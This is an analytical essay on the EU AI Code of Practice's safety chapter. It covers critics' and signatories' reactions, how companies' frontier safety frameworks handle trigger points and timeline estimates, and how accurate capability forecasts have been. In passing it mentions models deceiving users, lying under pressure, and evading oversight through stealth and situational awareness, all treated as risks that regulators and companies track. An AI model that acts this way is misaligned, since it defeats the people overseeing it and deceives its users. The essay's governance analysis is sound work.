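Campos defended the light approach because there is "not much going on" early in a training run. Campos thought occasional simple benchmarks were enough at that stage to be sure that no serious new risk had appeared. Saving expensive tests for later makes sense, but a low score on a quick test proves too little for anyone to be sure.

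Campos also used language models' ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which appeared without anyone having predicted it, to explain why companies should search for new kinds of risk. A company that repeats a fixed set of benchmarks could easily miss such a change. The Code requires companies to search for new kinds of risk in a full assessment, but not at every trigger point.

Campos mentioned that developers can use scaling law experiments to roughly forecast a model's abilities before training it. Papadatos listed forecasting among the things that a risk analysis must include, but trend forecasts are optional in that step. Papadatos did not mention the timeline estimates, which are mandatory.

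ALLAI and Papadatos worried about models that companies use only in-house. ALLAI pointed to leaks, misuse by insiders and careless testing. Papadatos treated such models as outside the Code and considered this gap especially serious for loss of control, because companies may use their most capable models for AI research without releasing them. Pistillo's argument about in-house systems shows that the law is less clear than that, but the concern is justified because a company could plausibly claim the exclusion.

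### How much should the public see?

After the final text appeared, five members of the European Parliament wrote a letter objecting to last-minute changes. Andrews reports that they accused the Commission of allowing elements on public transparency to be removed and the rules on risk assessment and mitigation to be weakened. The group included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and Axel Voss, who posted the letter online.

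Their second charge is only partly right for the provisions discussed here, since the final text cut back the forecasts but restored six-monthly reassessment.

Supporters and critics of the Code's publication rules differ mainly in how much they expect from the summaries. Papadatos wrote that companies must publish shortened versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and considered this a significant improvement because several companies had published no safety framework. ALLAI welcomed the principle but doubted that the public would learn much from redacted documents and high-level summaries. The Code's text supports ALLAI's caution, because it does not always require even a summary.

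Campos suspected that some companies already made their most useful risk estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. A company might estimate, for example, a 1% to 10% chance that someone will use its model to kill more than a thousand people. Under the Code, governments should at least get better information about these risks. A company might also keep private a forecast that its next model will be much more dangerous, for the same reason, and the AI Office might then be the only outside reader.

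ALLAI also claimed that the Code requires no report on a specific model before release. This is wrong, and ALLAI's own summary of the Code mentions the Model Report. A more accurate complaint would be that the AI Office may get the report too late to study it before customers can use the model.

### Did companies have too much influence on the drafts?

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting process, including better access, and had used them to weaken the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, April 2025). Two NGOs also filed a complaint about consultancies involved in the process, arguing that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest (Euronews, June 2025).

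Members of Parliament had made similar accusations in March. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared it would be weakened under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. In a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), lawmakers accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the member states had agreed. The Ada Lovelace Institute also called the third draft "considerably diluted" compared with the first. It cited a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers, but praised the draft for making external assessment harder to avoid.

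Nobody seriously disputes that companies had special access. Campos counted more than ten workshops with model providers and thought the workshops had helped, because few people know much about managing the risks of frontier AI. The Act gives companies a larger role. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations and academics may "support the process".

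The last round of drafting is harder to defend. ALLAI says several closed-door workshops with providers followed the few open rounds of feedback. In their July letter, the members of Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text.

The effect of this access on the testing and forecasting provisions is much less certain. The campaign groups published their investigation before the final text, and so before the largest cut to the forecasts. The chairs have not explained that cut publicly, and they signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Companies may have asked for the change, but the public record does not show that they did. Benifei said in a separate statement that model providers had "obtained important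 concessions", but the passage that Andrews quotes does not specify the concessions. CCIA Europe's complaints show that industry did not get everything it wanted.

Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that some officials judged the Code's success by whether large companies signed it. Companies could therefore threaten not to sign, which might have given them influence beyond their access to meetings. This is plausible, since a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have achieved little.

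### Why did others consider it a sound step?

The chairs and vice-chairs were naturally positive about their own work. In their closing statement, they called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. But they spent most of the statement on what the Commission still had to do. Besides narrowing the scope, they wanted it to:

- review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases
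- expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts
- set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers
- work more closely with other governments
- create a foresight unit to follow the frontier of AI development

The last request matters most for forecasting. The chairs had found that AI Office staff were excellent but always working towards urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to study where the technology was going. Companies would therefore send their forecasts to an office with little capacity to make its own.

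CSET's endorsement was more detached. It called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, which praises the chapter's clarity without implying that its requirements are strict enough.

The companies that signed mostly presented the Code as a continuation of their existing work. Anthropic wrote that the required Frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the Code would create a common baseline for transparency while leaving room for methods to change. OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces" safety measures it had already pioneered, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups. Neither company discussed timeline estimates or trigger points.

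ALLAI saw this continuity as a weakness, arguing that the Code formalises what companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar criticism of the third draft. It considered the draft a useful compliance tool that would not do much to raise standards, but saw real value in making existing practices consistent.

Campos and Papadatos answer this well by pointing out that companies had picked different practices, and none was best at everything. Papadatos noted that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and that Meta's left out loss of control, whereas every signatory must now cover both. Even if the chapter contained no new ideas, it would require each company to adopt practices that only its competitors had followed. Campos made a rough guess that companies would have to meet about three quarters of the commitments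 by mid-2026. Campos's and Papadatos's views are not fully independent, since Papadatos thanks Campos for comments on the article.

Other companies gave less specific reasons. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before reading the documents that the company would probably sign. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Mistral signed, though The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the company had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay of the AI Act. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. His view is compatible with the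 request for a delay, but neither is about the safety chapter.

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a paper by European Parliament researchers, describes the reception as mixed. It reports that large technology companies were divided, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

### Whose position had changed by 2026?

In August 2026, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. This shows that Meta does not reject European codes on principle, but it still had not signed the general-purpose AI Code in September.

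OpenAI's position was largely the same a year after signing. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI repeated its support for the Code and again described it as building on the company's earlier safety work. It also asked for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to change with the technology.

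Benifei's emphasis began to shift from the Code's text to its enforcement in July 2025, when he said that the Code's credibility depended on robust oversight and real consequences for companies that did not comply. The co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act took a similar position that month. They welcomed the Code and urged all providers to sign it in full, but warned against merely symbolic participation, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

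At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Benifei said that many companies already complied with the parts of the Code on mitigating risk. He argued that the AI Office now needed enough resources to match those companies, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*.

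## What have the signatories published?

The current public frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI contain no timeline estimates for the next risk tier. OpenAI's and xAI's trigger points concern releases and later events, such as incidents. Google names one trigger point during development, the end of a post-training run (training that follows pre-training, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning). These gaps don't show that any company has broken the Code, because the AI Office receives more information than the public does.

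### What companies have to make public

Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets a company's unredacted Framework. Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The company can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published. If all its models qualify as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its Framework.

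A company therefore has an obvious argument for keeping its timeline estimates private. The reasoning behind them is especially sensitive because it may include planned training runs and the test results of unreleased models. The argument is weaker for the estimates. If a company wrote that it saw a 50% chance of reaching its next cyber tier within 12 months, competitors would learn little that they couldn't guess from public trends, but hospitals and banks would have a better idea of how soon to strengthen their defences. A company could publish the range without the reasoning behind it.

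A company could also state that its full Framework contains estimates. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not say this in their public documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have withheld estimates or never made any.

Commercial secrecy is a less convincing reason for leaving out trigger points. A list of compute milestones might reveal the size of a training run, but a trigger point such as "after the end of pre-training" would reveal nothing of value.

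### Which documents are current

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one for regulators. OpenAI has had its voluntary Preparedness Framework since 2023 and last updated it in 2025. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. The document is also its framework under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

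Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic wants to keep this policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, so it covers additional legal requirements in separate documents. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which is for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements", according to Anthropic's overview of its safety commitments.

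Google has a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April and does not mention the Code. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member tentatively welcomes the decision not to write a separate compliance framework, and considers the separate ones at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. A good reason to prefer a single document is that regulators may learn little about how a company actually decides if it writes a separate framework for them. But separate documents let a company change its voluntary policy without reopening its legal commitments.

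xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. It refers to the Code's safety chapter in footnotes and uses much of the chapter's vocabulary.

| Company | Public document | Trigger points or timing of tests | Timeline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Release of an updated model; reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed | None |
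| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | Release of an updated model; a serious incident; riskier uses or integrations; reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has changed | None |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | End of a post-training run, for later versions of a model | None, but "alert thresholds" give early warning |
| Anthropic | Overview of its commitments, 23 July 2026 | "Defined intervals", which the overview does not specify | None mentioned in the description of its compliance framework |

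Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have also signed the Code. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies, based on versions from late 2025. The list includes Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework but nothing from Mistral.

### Trigger points that come late

OpenAI writes in its framework that it may run lighter-touch evaluations "from time to time" at appropriate trigger points, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

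The second example is a weak trigger point because it requires a reason for concern before the test is run, so the test can confirm a concern but can't be the first sign of one.

Three of xAI's four trigger points have the same weakness, because they depend on an incident, a riskier use or some other sign that the risk has changed. Only the fourth, the release of an updated model, would regularly lead to a test without such a sign.

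Neither company lists a date, an amount of compute or a training stage as a trigger point. In the earlier example of a 100-day pre-training run, they could complete the run without reaching any of the trigger points they have published. They may still run tests during that time. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development, and xAI writes that it applies its process during the phases of training "as appropriate". They may well have detailed schedules in the Frameworks they give the AI Office. But if the public versions were complete, it would be hard to argue that they satisfied Measure 1.2, which requires companies to set trigger points in advance for the whole lifecycle.

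Google's process is closer to what the Code describes. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment, a thorough test for dangerous abilities. It then handles later versions of the model in stages:

1. When a post-training run ends, Google compares checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the last version that it tested thoroughly. It looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks.
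2. If the new version seems stronger, Google considers whether the improvement could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It may use light versions of its dangerous-capability tests to find out.
3. If the improvement could do so, Google repeats the thorough assessment before it releases the new version externally.

This saves work on minor updates, and the trigger is definite, since Google always knows when a post-training run has ended. The main weakness is the first step, because training a model on biology data could make it much more useful for weapons work without greatly raising its general benchmark scores. Google also names no checks during pre-training. It may skip the thorough assessment if it gives a model only to a small group of trusted testers and judges the remaining risk acceptable.

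In its overview, Anthropic lists evaluations at "defined intervals" among the techniques it may use, but it doesn't define the intervals. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place.

The public documents also differ from the Code on how often companies repeat a full assessment. xAI promises one "at least once a year", whereas the Code normally requires one every six months for a company's most capable models. OpenAI adopts the six-month cycle but plans to skip an update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code allows this only if the model's propensities and affordances have not changed either. If a model became more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, OpenAI's exception would let it skip the update, but the Code's would not. OpenAI would still have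 to update its report if it had reason to believe the change undermined its conclusion about the risk.

### The closest things to a forecast

Google's alert thresholds come closest to a timeline estimate in these documents. Google organises its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next thorough assessment.

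Placing such a threshold requires a forecast. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on a test, the next assessment is four months away, and scores have been rising by five points a month. The alert threshold then has to be at 60 or lower:

80 − (4 × 5) = 60

If progress sped up to eight points a month, the threshold would have to fall to 48. Google DeepMind anticipates this and may test more often or move its thresholds if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". To judge this, it must estimate how fast its models are improving, but it publishes no figures.

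An alert threshold still provides much less information than the Code calls for. It gives warning only for the period until the next assessment, so if a model scores 30, the threshold does not show whether the critical level is one year away or three. Google can also respond to an alert by raising the threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original test was too easy, but outsiders might never learn of the change. Google aims to share information with governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, but it states no similar aim for alert thresholds.

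One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated research, includes expectations about the future. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A company also reaches it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold:

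- normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year
- double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year

This threshold is unusually precise, but it still leaves a lot to judgement, as a rough comparison with METR's time horizons shows. Their growth has risen from threefold to tenfold a year. Doubling the earlier pace would fit two years of threefold growth into one, giving ninefold growth, so progress on this single measure has slightly more than doubled. This doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its threshold, because the company looks at capabilities as a whole and its baseline includes the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Larger training runs and new methods may also explain much of the acceleration. Anyone forecasting when Anthropic will pass the threshold would have to judge why progress had sped up, and an outsider couldn't check that judgement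 without the company's internal data.

Other statements about the future are too vague to score. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public safety goals, Anthropic writes that capabilities will "improve rapidly in the coming years". The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, tracks dangerous capabilities that the company thought could emerge "over the short-to-medium term", which could mean one year or five. The final Code came out five months later, so its final text cannot have prompted Microsoft's statement.

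xAI lists "forecasting of general trends" among the ways it may gather information on a risk. This follows the Code's list of optional methods closely and does not commit xAI to publishing a forecast, or to any particular way of making one.

Anthropic promises in its roadmap to publicly grade its progress towards its safety goals. If a company graded its timeline estimates in the same way, outsiders could see how far to trust the next one.

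### Whether the published tiers could support an estimate

A timeline estimate needs a tier that people can recognise when a model reaches it. OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. A model in the second cyber tier can, for example, automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model in the third can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

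These descriptions are concrete enough to be useful, but they leave room for dispute. If a model succeeded against five of 20 well-protected systems, OpenAI could argue either way about whether five was "many". The document also doesn't state which tiers OpenAI's current models have reached, and readers would need to know that to interpret a date for reaching the next tier.

The companies have dealt better with tiers that shift as competitors' models improve. They measure some risks against fixed baselines, which makes an old forecast easier to check. For its second biological and chemical tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI.

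Harmful manipulation is the weakest area. OpenAI defines no tiers for it in its public document and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model across many accounts, but OpenAI would still need to define tiers and estimate when it will reach the next one. Google has a single manipulation level, also labelled exploratory.

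Google's scale for weapons risks has one critical level and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for significant but less severe harm. If Google follows its precautionary decision on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and treats the critical level as reached, the scale has no higher level to forecast. The GovAI staff member who reviewed the framework also points out that Google does not explain what separates "significant" from "severe" harm in practice, which leaves the difference between the two levels unclear. The reviewer calls Google's new level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to get around oversight and understand its surroundings) "notably vague".

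xAI doesn't define any tiers in its current framework. It nevertheless writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk. The whole sentence is identical to one in OpenAI's framework, which appeared a month earlier and does define tiers. xAI's passage on trigger points is also very similar to OpenAI's. xAI may have its own tiers in the Framework it gives the AI Office, but the shared wording is a reason not to treat its public text as strong evidence of how it works.

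An earlier xAI framework, from August 2025, was easier to check because it set numerical targets that outsiders could have tested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Neither target is in the June 2026 version, and xAI has published nothing equally precise in their place. The targets would still have made poor risk tiers under the Code, because they measure a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A model could refuse 99% of dangerous questions and still be able to answer all of them for someone who got around its safeguards.

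### How outsiders have compared the frameworks with the Code

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues. They searched companies' public documents for passages that resembled the Code's safety measures, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This supports the view that the Code mostly drew on existing practice.

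The method cannot show how well any company complied, and the researchers say they did not intend it to. A passage may cover only part of a measure, and a company may not do everything the passage describes. The mapping also uses the numbering of the third draft, which had 16 safety commitments, while the final text has ten. Some passages may therefore match draft measures that the chairs later weakened or removed. Campos, one of the researchers, later defended the final chapter.

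The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, from late 2025, is closer to the final text. A table in the index covers eight companies and lists the Code's measures beside any frameworks they had published. Four of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had signed the safety chapter. Meta had a framework but had not signed. The institute found no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

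The tables in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) help show what kinds of thresholds companies used. The institute found that Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative indicators, with two for each area of risk, while xAI had numerical ones. But the tables show little about the Code's influence, because they use versions of two signatories' frameworks that predate its final text, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May. The index also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral.

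Neither comparison covers the documents that companies published in 2026, which are much better evidence of the Code's influence because several companies had the final text when they wrote them.

### What changed after August 2025, and why

Companies had published safety frameworks long before the Code. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including in California. A company's framework may therefore resemble the Code because parts of the Code were based on it.

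California's law probably did more than the Code to make companies publish compliance documents, because it requires publication, while the Code requires a summary only where necessary. The timing also suggests this, since Anthropic released its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the framework as its response to the law. On 30 December, xAI (2025) published a framework that it said complied with the same law.

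The Code had a clearer effect on what the documents contain, and xAI's document provides the best evidence. The December 2025 version covered two major categories of risk. The June 2026 version covers the four risks that the Code specifies and cites the Code as their source. It also adds trigger points and a rule, like the one in Measure 4.2, that xAI "will only proceed" if it has found the risks acceptable. California's law cannot easily explain these additions, because it had been in force since January. A more likely reason is that the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August, about a month after the new version took effect.

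Anthropic made a similar change. When it announced its compliance framework, it did not list harmful manipulation among the risks covered. Papadatos had noticed the same gap in the company's voluntary policy. By July 2026, Anthropic listed manipulation among the framework's risks. The Code is the most likely reason, because manipulation is one of its four specified risks but is not among the catastrophic risks in California's law.

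OpenAI addressed both the Code and California's law in one framework, and in its announcement named both as reasons for publishing it. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from California's law. The framework also covers some internal use of models because of that law, in particular the risk that a model gets around oversight. The lighter-touch evaluations, the six-monthly review of Model Reports and the exception for similarly safe models come from the Code.

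The evidence is less direct for Google, which doesn't mention the Code in its framework, but some of the framework's wording is very close to the Code's. For example, Google will review the framework early if it has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The Code has almost the same condition for an early review. The GovAI reviewer also thinks the new version makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. The Code probably influenced this version, though Google may have had some of these procedures before it wrote them down.

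The other companies are also hard to judge, mainly because a company can adopt the Code's vocabulary without testing its models any differently. Anthropic said that much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and OpenAI describes its new framework as building on the Preparedness Framework. No public document shows that any company now runs more checks during training than it did before August 2025.

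Timeline estimates would be easier to trace to the Code because California's law does not require them. If a signatory published one with probabilities, an explicit tier and reasons, that would be good evidence that the Code had changed the company's behavior.

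## How accurate can forecasts of this kind be?

Since 2024, most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, sometimes by several years. A company that estimates when its models will reach the next risk tier can also underestimate the pace of progress. It can measure its current model badly, which gives the forecast the wrong starting point. And it can predict a capability correctly but misjudge the risk, because a model that does well on a test does not necessarily make an attack more likely.

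### The pace of progress

The longest record comes from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested 12 frontier models on 170 software and research tasks. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. They then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

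Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average.

Later estimates were much shorter. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and got 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had a figure of about 3.6 months. The choice of figure makes a large difference to a company that is three doublings below its next tier:

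| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | About 7 months | 21 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 135 days | 13 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 11 months |

The original study's confidence interval would not have prepared a company for progress this fast. It put the doubling time at 166 to 240 days, or 16 to 24 months for three doublings. The interval accounted for chance in which tasks METR used, but not for the possibility that progress would speed up. There were hints of a speed-up, however. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was well above the long-run trend, and that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

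Two models show the size of the error. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, o3 had a time horizon of about two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten months after o3. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, Opus 4.6's would have been about 5.4 hours.

The data cannot show when growth will slow either. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains why METR does not fit a curve that levels off to its data. The early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

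### Measuring what a model can do now

Measuring the starting point has become harder as models have become too capable for the existing tests. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its January test set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a company with this model has a tier that starts at 160 hours, and knows for certain that its models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months:

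| True time horizon today | Doublings to 160 hours | Time to the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 4.9 | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 3.7 | 13 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months |

In the hypothetical estimate for a company with a 20-hour model, an error of one doubling in the starting point mattered less than an error in the pace. Here the interval for the starting point spans 3.6 doublings, which alone moves the date by 13 months. A company can narrow the interval by building more long tasks, as METR has since done, but that requires timing people on week-long projects, which is slow and expensive.

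Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The growth rate of time horizons seems easier to measure than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. If the company keeps using the same tests, such an error affects how much real work a 160-hour model can do, but not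 when its model reaches 160 hours on the company's own scale.

Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length is an equal step in difficulty. Tasks of two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and the one-hour models of early 2025 may therefore have been easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes. But nobody knows whether it will keep doing so up to 160 hours.

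The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length it completes half of the time. At the current pace, a tier that requires 80% reliability is therefore seven to nine months further away than the same tier at 50%. If a company's definition of a tier omits the success rate, its forecast is ambiguous by that much.

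### Other tasks and real work

Most tiers are not about self-contained software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a company can't use a starting point from software for biology. The recent speed-up may not carry over either, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted in training.

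Models seem to be worse at tasks that require judgement than at tasks with verifiable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection of the METR trend with figures on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the projection gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the estimate based on OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

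That ratio overstates the error in METR's measurements, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratio for OpenAI was 33. Staff may also give models some tasks that nobody could complete, though Naam responds to this objection. Even so, a gap that large would matter a great deal for a tier such as "can automate most AI research", because a company that forecast the tier from benchmarks could expect it years too early, whereas most forecasters have made the opposite error.

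### From ability to risk

A company can predict when its models will reach a risk tier without knowing how likely an attack is. But it needs some idea of the danger to decide where to set the tier and how much to spend preparing for it.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the largest study of this step, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

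A fivefold increase is large, but it reflects opinion about an event with almost no historical data. Forecasters could check their estimates against a later trial, in which the research group Active Site randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The trial found no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the whole series of tasks, even though o3 had already scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the written test.

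*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares predictions of the trial's results with the actual results. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. They also thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful.

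A company that defines its biological risk tier by a written test may accurately forecast when a model will reach that tier and still be years off about when a model will become dangerous. A tier based on trials with people would reflect the danger more closely, but a company can't run a weeks-long trial at every checkpoint.

### How forecasters have done

The biology study also included a capability forecast, which was badly wrong. Most participants did not expect a model to match the team of virologists until after 2030, but further testing suggested that o3, released in April 2025, had already done so. The participants were not AI developers, and a developer with access to unreleased models should do better. But a company that relied on outside experts like these, as the Code allows, would have expected the capability at least five years too late.

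Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, and some of its questions were close to what a company has to predict:

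| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that models complete 80% of the time | Most participants: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most, but still much too low. These are only a few questions, and one unexpected acceleration may explain most of the misses, so they don't prove that forecasters will underestimate progress next time.

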